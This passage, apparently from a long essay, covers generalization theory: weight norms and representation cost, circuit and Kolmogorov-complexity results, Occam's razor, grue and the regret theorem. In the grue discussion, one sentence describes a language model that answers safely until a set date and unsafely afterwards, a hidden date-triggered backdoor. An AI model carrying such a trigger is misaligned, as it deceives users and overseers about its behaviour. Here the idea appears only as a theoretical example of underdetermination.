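Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies here too. Suppose there are N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k answers, and the learner has seen the complete functions for the first m problems. There are k^n possible functions, and we can treat each one as a single answer. The learner must then predict the answer for problem m + 1 from the answers for problems 1 to m, as in the original theorem, with N inputs and k^n answers. Each of the k^n functions therefore comes next in an equal share of the remaining possibilities.

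With two inputs and two possible answers, for example, there are four possible functions. If nine of ten problems have turned out to have the same function, the tenth could still have any of the four, and counting the possibilities gives no reason to expect the same one again.

The same holds for evolution in a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function, and every day the creatures that give the wrong answer to a new input die. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, a fraction 1/k of the remaining creatures survives each day, where k is the number of possible answers, however long selection has gone on. If functions computed by simple circuits are more common at the start, the survival rate can rise above 1/k when the right answers come from a simple function.

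This result, too, concerns an average over all possibilities, so past problems can still help a learner that already assumes future ones will resemble them. Such a learner could average the functions from earlier problems and use the result as its centre g. The bound 2C‖f\* − g‖/√m will then be small if the next target is close to g, but a target far from g will be harder to learn than it would have been without that experience. How easy a target is to learn therefore depends on the learner, including the problems it has seen before.

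## Whether a small weight norm means a simple function

A learner that searches outwards from zero reaches low-norm functions first, but these functions need not be simple in any other sense. Neural networks raise a more basic problem, because the norm is a property of the weights, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

### One function, many norms

One unit of a two-layer ReLU network with a single input outputs a·[wx + b]₊, where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply w and b by 10 and divide a by 10, the output stays the same for every x. But if a and w both start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Adding two units that cancel each other also increases the norm without changing the function.

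A large weight norm therefore doesn't imply a complicated function. This may be partly why Jiang and colleagues found the weight norm almost useless for predicting the generalization gap. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the path norm, which predicted the gap better.

The usual remedy is to take the smallest norm of any network that computes the function, its *representation cost*. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost for two-layer networks as the smallest possible value of

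½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over the hidden units and leaves out the biases. For each unit, ½(a² + ‖w‖²) is at least |a|·‖w‖, because the difference between them is ½(|a| − ‖w‖)². Rescaling the unit until |a| = ‖w‖ makes the two equal. The cost is therefore the smallest possible sum of the products |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖. Weight decay on both layers thus amounts to fixing each ‖wᵢ‖ at 1 and penalizing the absolute values of the output weights, an equivalence that goes back to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*.

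Minimizing the training loss plus a multiple of the squared weights is then the same as minimizing the training loss plus a multiple of the representation cost. This holds for any network with more hidden units than training examples.

### What shallow networks penalize

For functions of one input, Savarese and colleagues found an exact formula. The representation cost of f is the larger of two numbers:

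∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

The first is the total change in slope. Each hidden unit bends the function at one point, where it changes the slope by |a|·|w|, so the sum of these products can't be smaller than the total change. The second is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two ends. Only units with positive w are active far to the right, and only those with negative w far to the left, so the two slopes add up to the sum of all aᵢwᵢ. The absolute value of that sum can't exceed the sum of the products |aᵢ|·|wᵢ|. The theorem shows that networks can bring the sum of products down to the larger of these two lower bounds, or arbitrarily close to it.

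We can apply the formula to the toy problem over the real numbers. All four functions in the table pass through the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11).

| Function | Total change in slope | End slopes added, absolute value | Cost | Value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) = x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 up to x = 4, then x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x up to x = 11, then 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The real cubic from 0 to 18, straight lines outside | 497 | 474 | 497 | −352 |

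f₁ has a much lower penalty than the cubic, which matches intuition. But f₁ doesn't have the lowest penalty among functions that fit the data. That minimum is 1, and the functions that attain it can take any value from 0 to 4 at input 0.

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines gives a minimum-norm fit, if the slopes at the two ends are right. The minimum-norm fit is often not unique. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a small weight penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible value of the training objective but computed different functions.

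Which fit has the smallest norm also depends on which weights are penalized. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) adds a linear term to the network and leaves it out of the penalty. Straight lines then have zero penalty, and f₁ becomes the only minimum-norm fit in the toy problem.

Their paper extends the formula to functions of d inputs using the Radon transform, which gives a function's integrals over all hyperplanes. For sufficiently smooth functions, the cost is proportional to the total absolute size of the (d + 1)-th derivative of these integrals as the hyperplanes move. Narrow spikes therefore have a high cost. In three dimensions, a certain smooth bump of height 1 and radius r has a cost of about 46/r, so making it ten times narrower multiplies the cost by ten. Ongie and colleagues consider this desirable, since a learner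 could otherwise fit the data at low cost with a spike at each training point.

This norm does not come from any kernel. If two different ReLU units each have norm 1, their sum and their difference both have norm 2. In a kernel's function space, the squared norms of the sum and the difference would have to add up to 4, but here they add up to 8.

### How depth changes the cost

The pyramid function of two inputs, [1 − |x₁| − |x₂|]₊, is easy to write down, but Ongie and colleagues prove that no two-layer network with a finite weight norm can represent it, however wide the network is. A small three-layer network computes it exactly, because the first hidden layer can compute the absolute values and the second can apply the outer ReLU.

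*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) defines *representation cost* similarly for deeper networks, as the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function, divided by the number of layers, L. A ReLU network's output can't change faster than the product of its layers' norms, a fact used in a proof in *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026). It follows that the function s·[x]₊, which has slope s for positive x, has a representation cost of s^(2/L). The representation cost of a slope of 10 is therefore ten times that of a slope of 1 with two layers, but only about 1.6 times with ten layers.

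Researchers have not agreed on a single norm for deep networks. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) relates its own norm to several others, including the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalizes. With these norms we can tell which functions a given architecture can represent with a small norm, but those functions are not necessarily simple. Two recent results compare norms with notions of simplicity from computer science.

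### Small circuits and residual networks

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) compares residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input, with circuits of AND, OR and NOT nodes. Such a circuit reads a function's input in binary and returns an approximation of its output, also in binary. The circuit usually needs more nodes as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the number of nodes grows like ε^(−γ), a smaller γ means the function is easier to compute.

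Finding the smallest circuit for a task is a discrete problem, and no known algorithm does much better than brute force. But Jacot discovered that the problem becomes more regular when γ is above 2, a range he calls "harder than Monte Carlo". Estimating an average to within ε by random sampling takes about ε^(−2) samples, and in this range the size of one accurate circuit already exceeds that number. We can therefore approximate a weighted average of many functions by sampling crude circuits often and accurate corrections rarely, and the total size is of the same order as for one function. Up to a constant factor, the functions that circuits can approximate within a given size limit then form a convex set, which means that the set contains the averages of its members. Convexity often makes optimization much easier.

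In its simplest form, Jacot's measure for ResNets multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to that weight, and adds up the products. Unlike the ordinary weight norm, this sum doesn't change when a unit is rescaled, because a weight that becomes ten times larger has ten times less effect per unit of change.

A pruning argument connects the measure to circuit size. Let sᵢ be the product for weight i, and let S be the sum of all the products. Suppose we randomly remove weights, keeping weight i at a rate λᵢ, and enlarge the remaining ones to compensate. Weight i then contributes about sᵢ²/λᵢ to the squared error. Setting λᵢ = sᵢS/ε² makes the total squared error ε² and leaves at most about S²/ε² weights. A network with a small S is therefore close to one with few connections, which a small circuit can imitate.

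This argument treats the output as linear in each weight. The rigorous version needs a more complicated measure, R(θ), which also depends on the largest activations and how steeply the later layers respond to them.

The main theorem relates R(θ) to circuit size in both directions. If ResNets can approximate a function to within ε with R(θ) of about ε^(1−ω), for some ω above 1, then circuits with about ε^(−2ω) nodes can approximate it too. Conversely, if circuits with about ε^(−ω) nodes can approximate the function and it is sufficiently continuous, then such ResNets exist. The construction replaces AND and OR with minimum and maximum, and NOT with a change of sign, all of which ReLU networks can compute.

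The two exponents differ by a factor of 2. Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back could therefore square its size, so a circuit with 1,000 nodes might become one with a million, even before counting the theorem's unspecified constants. Minimizing R(θ) guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible size. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions with very irregular intermediate steps, and shows that the gap is much smaller for compositions of smooth functions.

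Because of the continuity condition, a low R(θ) reflects smoothness as well as a small circuit. A step function, for example, needs only a tiny circuit, but its jump violates the condition.

Jacot derives a generalization bound by counting circuits. There are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T nodes, and the logarithm of this number is about 15,000 for T = 1,000. The proof then treats these circuits as a finite class, much as we did with the 361 straight lines, and adds a term for the approximation error. It does not use Rademacher complexity or symmetrization.

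Whether gradient descent minimizes R(θ) is still an open question. Jacot hopes that the convexity will help answer it, but the problem is not convex in the weights themselves.

### Short programs and looped transformers

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a sharper result for a different architecture. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in a fixed programming language. Unlike circuit size, it does not depend on how long the program runs.

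The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass adds a position to its context, so it never runs out of memory and can imitate any computer program. Its weights have constant precision: each is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights of any such network that computes f. Musat proves that

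N(f)/δ² ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for sums of other powers of the weights, with the exponent of δ changed to match.

The power used in the norm hardly matters because the norm is essentially a count of the non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight has magnitude at least δ and so adds at least δ² to the squared norm, which means the number of non-zero weights is at most the squared norm divided by δ². If weights could be arbitrarily small, a small norm would not limit how many were non-zero.

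A low-norm network has a short program. Suppose the network has n non-zero weights. A unit with no non-zero incoming weights always outputs zero, so we can delete it, which leaves at most about n units. We then list the non-zero weights. Specifying each one's column takes about log₂ n bits, and the rows and values add only a constant number of bits per weight on average. Together with a fixed program that simulates the transformer, the description takes about n log₂ n bits. The shortest program, whose length is K bits, can't be longer than this, so n must be at least about K/log₂ K.

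**From a program to a network.** The second half of the proof stores a program of K bits in the positions of non-zero weights that all have the same value, δ. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place k non-zero entries in a b × b matrix. Each non-zero entry therefore stores at least log₂(b²/k) bits, which is close to log₂ K when the program is very long and b is chosen well.

The network also has to read its own weights. A row pointer and a column pointer move through the matrix and retrieve one entry per loop. This takes a number of weights proportional to b, which is eventually negligible compared with k. A fixed part of the network then decodes the program and runs it.

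"Eventually" can mean only for very long programs. Suppose δ = 1, so that the weights are −1, 0 or 1. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's choice of matrix and the circuit that reads it need up to about 400,000 non-zero weights. For a billion bits, they still need up to about three times K/log₂ K. These figures come from one construction, so the true minimum may be closer to K/log₂ K.

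### A generalization bound from the description

The list of non-zero weights is also a code for networks, so the Occam bound applies to it. With n non-zero weights of size δ and m training examples, Musat's bound on the generalization gap is approximately

√((n log₂ n + Cn)/m),

where C is an unspecified constant and the small confidence term is missing. For n = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, the penalty is about 0.36 if we ignore C. Networks that fit the training data perfectly have a better bound without the square root, about 0.13. The total number of weights does not appear, so the network can be far larger than the training set.

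Musat also shows that a weight penalty can give nearly optimal compression. The training data can be encoded by first describing a function and then using it to describe the data. For tasks of growing complexity, the function that minimizes the training loss plus the right multiple of N(f) keeps the total number of bits close to the smallest possible.

The multiple must be about log₂ of that smallest total, divided by δ², to cancel the logarithm in the theorem. We don't know this total in advance, but a rough guess is enough, because guessing two million bits instead of one million raises the logarithm only from 19.9 to 20.9.

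### Minimum norms and typical networks

Musat's theorem concerns the smallest norm over all weights and architectures, not what training finds. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a method that always found the smallest norm would let us approximate it for long programs. Training can therefore at best approximate the minimum on some problems. Musat leaves the training dynamics as an open question.

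The result also doesn't carry over to common priors on weights. Drawing small weights at random doesn't necessarily make short programs more likely. Musat examined looped transformers of growing size with independent random weights, all from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network is useless, because producing any output requires a unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output, and such units almost never occur in a huge network with so few connections.

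Making each function's probability shrink exponentially with its minimum norm also fails. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity near K, but the penalty's exponent is only about K/log₂ K, so the total grows without limit and can't be scaled to 1. Musat's negative results are only partial, since random networks with many non-zero weights might still favour simple functions in some other way. Mingard and colleagues found such a preference in ordinary, non-looping networks.

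### What the norm-based account gains

These theorems show why a norm penalty can favour simple functions, which the Rademacher bound could not. In Musat's setting, a function with a small minimum norm has a short program. There are few short programs, so a learner that fits the data with one of them has a generalization guarantee, just as it would with any other small class chosen in advance.

The Rademacher complexity of a class doesn't depend on the norms of its functions. Adding the real cubic to every function in a class with small norms gives them all large norms but, like adding any other fixed function, leaves the class exactly as flexible as before.

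Zero is special in the description-length argument because a missing connection needs no description. But a learner who already has reference weights can use them in place of zero by describing only the changes from them, as Zhu, Alur and Kang did with a pretrained language model.

The architecture then determines which functions the penalty favors. A short program can compute the parity of 21 coordinates by looping through them and flipping one bit at each −1. A looped transformer can therefore compute parity on any number of coordinates with the same weights. But under the kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network, parity on 21 coordinates has a very large norm and is very hard to learn.

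## Whether a preference for simplicity can be justified

For looped transformers, Musat's theorem turns a preference for small weights into a preference for short programs. This would be a good reason to penalize the norm if short programs predicted better than other functions that fit the data equally well. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether learning theory can show that short programs do predict better.

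### Simple functions and simple classes

Sterkenburg recounts a 1978 argument by the computer scientist Judea Pearl about how the complexity of a hypothesis relates to its credibility. If we write each hypothesis as a sentence in a formal language and admit only short sentences, the class of hypotheses is small, because few sentences are short. A hypothesis from this class that fits the data therefore has a good generalization guarantee.

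Pearl called simplicity "only incidental" here, because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result. Blumer and co-authors nevertheless argued in 1987 that Occam's razor produces hypotheses that will probably predict well. Herrmann replied in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small classes of hypotheses with long descriptions and has a similar guarantee. Limiting description length is only one of many ways to keep a class small.

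Counting parameters works no better. A classifier that labels x by the sign of sin(ωx) has only one parameter, yet it can fit any number of labels because the digits of ω/π can store them. With ω = 1011π, the sign at each of the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 depends on whether one digit of 1011 is even (+) or odd (−): the tens digit for 0.1, the hundreds digit for 0.01 and the thousands digit for 0.001. This gives the labels −, + and −, and other digits give the other seven patterns. Longer numbers can fit more points in the same way.

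Description length also depends on the language used. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact independent of the encoding determines which functions are simple. They cite Herrmann and a 1999 critique of Occam's razor by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this problem in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

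Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, because it applies to objects that are green if examined before that date and blue otherwise. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. In a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention the date. A language model trained to give safe answers raises the same problem, because its training data fit both the rule "answer safely" and the rule "answer safely until a certain date and unsafely afterwards".

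As with grue, which function is shorter to write in the toy problem depends on the language. If a language has a single symbol for x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), f₂ is one symbol long, while f₁ needs that symbol and a correction.

The flexibility of a class is more robust. Renaming colours or functions does not change which labellings a class can produce, so its VC dimension stays the same. Sterkenburg therefore considers VC dimension a plausible measure of simplicity, though only for classes. By this measure, the class of one-parameter sine classifiers is maximally complex. Domingos had objected to this, but it seems right because the class can fit any labels.

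Redescribing the examples can still change the VC dimension. If we treat every pair of observations as a single observation, the dimension falls. But the sample also shrinks, as Sterkenburg points out, so the guarantee does not improve.

### The case for small classes

Sterkenburg's first argument starts from the goal of having a guarantee, valid for every source of data, that a learner will probably find nearly the best function in its class. For binary classifiers, such a guarantee exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension makes it stronger. Someone who wants the guarantee should therefore express what they know about a problem as a class that is no more flexible than necessary. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends justification, and it does not assume that the truth is simple.

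We have to use prior knowledge to limit how far we pursue simplicity. A class with a single function has a VC dimension of 0, but it leaves nothing to learn.

Domingos objected that a small class helps only if one of its members happens to fit the data, and that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, and defends a guarantee relative to the chosen class. On this view, which has a long history in the philosophy of science, inquiry always begins with beliefs we already hold, and the useful question is how to improve them. Domingos has described learning as a lever that turns a little knowledge into a lot.

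This defence works when we know enough to choose a small class. In many applications of machine learning we do not, and then the advice to choose one is of little use.

### Trading fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg's second argument, from a 2026 sequel, covers larger classes. It supports structural risk minimization, which divides a large class into subclasses and penalizes the more flexible ones. The guarantee is weaker because the number of examples the learner needs can depend on the function we compare it with.

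Minimizing the training error alone cannot provide even this weaker guarantee if the class has infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg proves this by comparing the learner with any fixed function h in the class. For a sample of size m, the proof uses a source with 2m equally likely inputs on which the class can fit any labels, and each label agrees with h with probability 2/3. Many inputs appear only once in the sample, some with a label that disagrees with h. A learner that minimizes the training error fits these labels too. With probability above 1/45, its test error is at least 1/48 higher than that of h, however large m is.

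The proof rules out one method but does not show that every successful method must penalize flexibility. Sterkenburg concedes this and mentions a possible exception, cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out data.

The philosopher John Norton raises the more basic objection that only background facts can justify an inductive inference, and that talk of simplicity merely stands in for such facts. In curve fitting, trying some families of curves first is sensible only if they correspond to stronger or more probable processes. The justification would then be circular, because a preference for simple classes would be good only in a world where such classes tend to fit.

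Sterkenburg answers that a strategy can be clever without being a claim about the world. Suppose we divide a class into 100 nested subclasses, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and give each an equal share of the failure probability δ. The penalty for a subclass of dimension d is proportional to √(d + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)), compared with √(100 + ln(1/δ)) for the undivided class. Dividing the class lowers the penalty for 95 of the 100 subclasses. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 44% lower for dimension 25 and 2% higher for dimension 100. We therefore gain a lot if a subclass of low dimension contains a good function, and lose little if none does.

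This does little to help an unlucky learner, for whom the original bound was already too weak. Sterkenburg replies that such a learner will probably notice the bad luck. The bound for an early subclass is tight, so if the learner selects a function from it, the learner can tell roughly how good that function is from its training error. Having to go far down the list also suggests that the list did not suit the problem. In either unlucky case, we can choose another list.

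This reply leaves out a problem with going back. If we use the old data to choose a new list, we have no guarantee for that list on those data, for the same reason that we could not choose H₂ after seeing the three observations. We would need fresh examples or have to reserve a share of δ for the second list in advance.

Flexibility matters even though we are free to set the shares as we like, because no share can reduce a subclass's penalty below the level set by its own flexibility. We can cancel the differences between the 100 subclasses by giving each one a share e times larger than the one before, but then every subclass has almost the same penalty as the undivided class, so dividing the class brings no benefit. Flexibility drops out only if each subclass contains a single function, in which case the differences in penalty depend only on our preferences.

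The general advice to penalize flexible classes is therefore not circular, but the case for any particular list is, because the argument works just as well for someone who puts H₂ before the straight lines.

### A gap in newer explanations

Neural networks that fit random labels do not seem to follow either piece of advice, since their classes are flexible and they predict well even without an explicit penalty. Many researchers therefore explain their success by a preference for simple functions among those that fit perfectly. Mikhail Belkin, for example, proposes selecting the smoothest function that fits the data, and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

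Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such explanations first identify a preference in the training procedure, such as one for small norms, then describe it as a preference for simplicity, and finally assume that such a preference is good for prediction. In the classical theory, a theorem connected the simplicity of a class of functions to generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions, and say that these explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on the theorem.

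Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this goes beyond the no free lunch theorem, which implies that every learner needs a preference that suits its data. The classical theory could at least explain a small generalization gap without assuming that the preference suits the data, because a small class has a small gap even if it is the wrong class. This doesn't work for an interpolator. Its training error is zero, so its generalization gap is its test error, and any explanation of one also explains the other.

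They consider several ways to justify the missing step, without endorsing any:

- **The world is simple.** The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of inductive reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing more basic can justify this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the corresponding claim about the world hard to believe in such generality. They add that we cannot infer it from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success.
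- **People make the data simple.** Scientists decide what to measure, how to classify it and what to leave out, which may leave patterns that a learner can find. This is plausible for a curated collection of photographs. It explains less about text from the internet, where people do little beyond collecting it.
- **Particular kinds of data are simple in particular ways.** Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that photographs have characteristic correlations among many pixels, and similar structure at different scales, which deep networks are well suited to exploit.

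The local approach seems the most promising because we can test it one field at a time. It also fits the evidence that no single preference works everywhere. Teney and co-authors report that the usual preference of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. The result on minimum-norm interpolation with junk features is local in the same sense, because it depends on facts about the input distribution. But the local approach gives up the hope of a general principle, since calling both preferences "simplicity" adds nothing if images favour one and tables another.

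### Flexible classes and structured data

Wilson denies that there is much of a mystery, and recommends large classes of functions with a soft inductive bias towards those we can compress. In Wilson's view, hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably harmful.

Wilson's evidence includes work on symmetry. A network for molecules can be constrained to treat a molecule and its rotated copy alike. In 2021, Finzi and co-authors published *residual pathway priors*, a method that encourages the symmetry without enforcing it. It often did as well as a network with exactly the right constraint. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, it did much better than the constrained network.

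The theoretical part of the case relies on the Occam bound, with a code based on Kolmogorov complexity. The size of a network's compressed file gives an upper limit on that complexity. If the network fits the data and the file is small, the bound guarantees good predictions, even if the class contains every possible program. This looks like the theorem about single functions that Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find.

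They reply in a footnote that such bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under it, so the bound relies on an assumption about the problem. We do need an assumption to expect, before training, that a small file will be enough. But the bound itself is valid without one, and after training we can check the size of the file. The bound also still holds if we exchange codewords, so it does not concern simplicity in any absolute sense.

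Noisy labels also limit what the Occam bound can explain. Suppose there are two possible labels, all inputs are distinct and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.72 bits per example, and any function that fits all the labels must contain this information. Its Occam penalty is therefore almost always at least 0.50, which is no better than guessing, although the best possible test error on such labels is 0.20. A sharper version of the bound for perfect fits still gives about 0.39. The bound can explain why a network that could fit noise predicts well after training on clean data, but it is much less informative about a network that has fitted a lot of noise.

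Wilson also relies on a 2023 paper by Goldblum and co-authors on the no free lunch theorem. They found that neural networks, especially large transformers, tend to favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that real data have low complexity too, so one kind of model can do well on many different problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not disagree, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why we should expect it to stay low. Past success cannot settle this, because the no free lunch theorem also applies to learning from past problems.

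That objection is decisive if the aim is to justify induction from nothing, but weaker if the aim is to explain why today's networks work. Scientists routinely explain successes using facts they learned through induction. A theory of flight, for example, assumes that air will behave tomorrow as it does today. The explanation does need evidence, independent of the networks' success, that the data are simple. One way to get some is to run an ordinary compression program on a dataset.

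### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving up on absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they ask instead which methods of prediction are accessible to us. We would like to predict about as well as any method we could have used, though we can't hope to match one that has next year's sports results built into it.

Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest string that leads to it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, even when compressed. A command that downloads it is short, and for someone who knows the play by heart, the title is enough. Accessibility thus depends on what a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. Adding more text does not always make information more accessible. In Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books,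 the directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book.

This gives an answer to the toy problem. We can easily write a program that settles on f₁ after the first observation. But the formula for f₂ contains the inputs 4, 8 and 11, so we had no accessible way to single it out before we had all three observations. H₂ feels tailored to the data because we need the data to describe it. That would not be true for someone who already had a reason to write down x³ − 4x².

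### The regret theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that predicts a sequence x one bit at a time. At each step it gives a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. A learner that always gives each possibility 50% has a loss of one bit per step.

Suppose we combine many predictors by giving the i-th one a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to at most 1. The combination gives x a probability of at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gives it. Taking logarithms,

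loss of the combination ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

This bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, and does not require independent examples. If a predictor has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the combination's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that predictor's, which over a million steps is at most 0.0001 bits per step on average.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, combines all computer programs in this way and gives shorter programs more weight. Its weakness is that log₂(1/wᵢ) can be very large. For a predictor whose code contains ten billion bits of trained weights, it is about ten billion, so the bound is useless except for enormous sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give every program access to a store of background information, q, which they call an oracle. If q contains the trained weights, a short program can look them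 up.

Write M(q) for Solomonoff induction with access to q. The regret theorem says that, for any predictor p and any sequence x,

loss of M(q) − loss of p ≤ I(p : x) + a constant,

where I(p : x) is the information about x that the code of p adds to q. The constant depends only on the choice of a reference computer.

The proof follows from the definition of I(p : x), which is the amount by which M(q)'s loss on x would fall if M(q) could also read the code of p. With that code, M(q) could run p, so its loss would be at most the loss of p plus a constant. Subtracting this loss from M(q)'s loss without the code gives the theorem.

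The theorem measures information by the predictor's own performance, so its substance comes from a companion result, which shows that no short program can create information about x that is not already in q, even with random bits. A predictor can therefore beat M(q) by a wide margin only if someone has put information about the answers into its code. Measuring information this way also improves on counting the length of the code. A predictor that uses an endless supply of random bits has an infinitely long description, but those bits contain no information about x, so M(q) still does nearly as well.

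### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions. If x is a million coin tosses, M(q) will lose about a million bits, while a predictor that contains the tosses loses none. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

M(q) also requires unlimited computation, so nobody can run it. For any computable predictor, another that takes about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite can do infinitely better. Practical systems can at best approximate M(q), and its guarantee doesn't apply to them.

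The constant also makes the result depend on language again. The three observations in the toy problem contain about 13 bits, and a constant of a few dozen bits is larger than that, so the theorem cannot determine what to predict at input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Leike and Hutter that universal priors can favour any sequences we like up to a given length. They respond by putting every language we know into q and choosing a reference computer that keeps the constants small. But that is another choice, and the arrangement of q still determines which items have short addresses.

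A learner's background information might make "grue" the easier word, so that the rule "all emeralds are grue" has 2²⁰ times the weight of "all emeralds are green". Both rules fit every emerald seen before the date in grue's definition. When the first new emerald after that date is green, the learner loses about 20 bits. This observation refutes the grue rule, and the learner predicts correctly from then on.

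The theorem thus limits how much the wrong word can worsen predictions, without showing that green is the right word. Twenty bits hardly matter in a long sequence of predictions, but they matter a great deal to someone who needs the first prediction after the date to be right.

Sterkenburg's guarantees depend on a class that the learner chose, and the regret theorem depends on q in much the same way. But we do not choose q freely, because it consists of the information we happen to have. Accessibility is therefore less arbitrary than a preference for simplicity in some favourite language, though it may still be unreliable, since nothing guarantees that our information will be relevant to the next problem.

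Accessibility also does not yet fill the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues found. It would explain why neural networks predict well only if training favours accessible functions and real data are predictable from the information available to the network. Ebtekar and colleagues say there is only preliminary evidence that modern systems approximate universal induction. Some of it comes from networks that predicted well on new inputs after being trained on the outputs of random programs. They point out that the training data cannot fully explain this success, because any behaviour on new inputs would have been consistent with those data. The networks must therefore have had a suitable preference before training.
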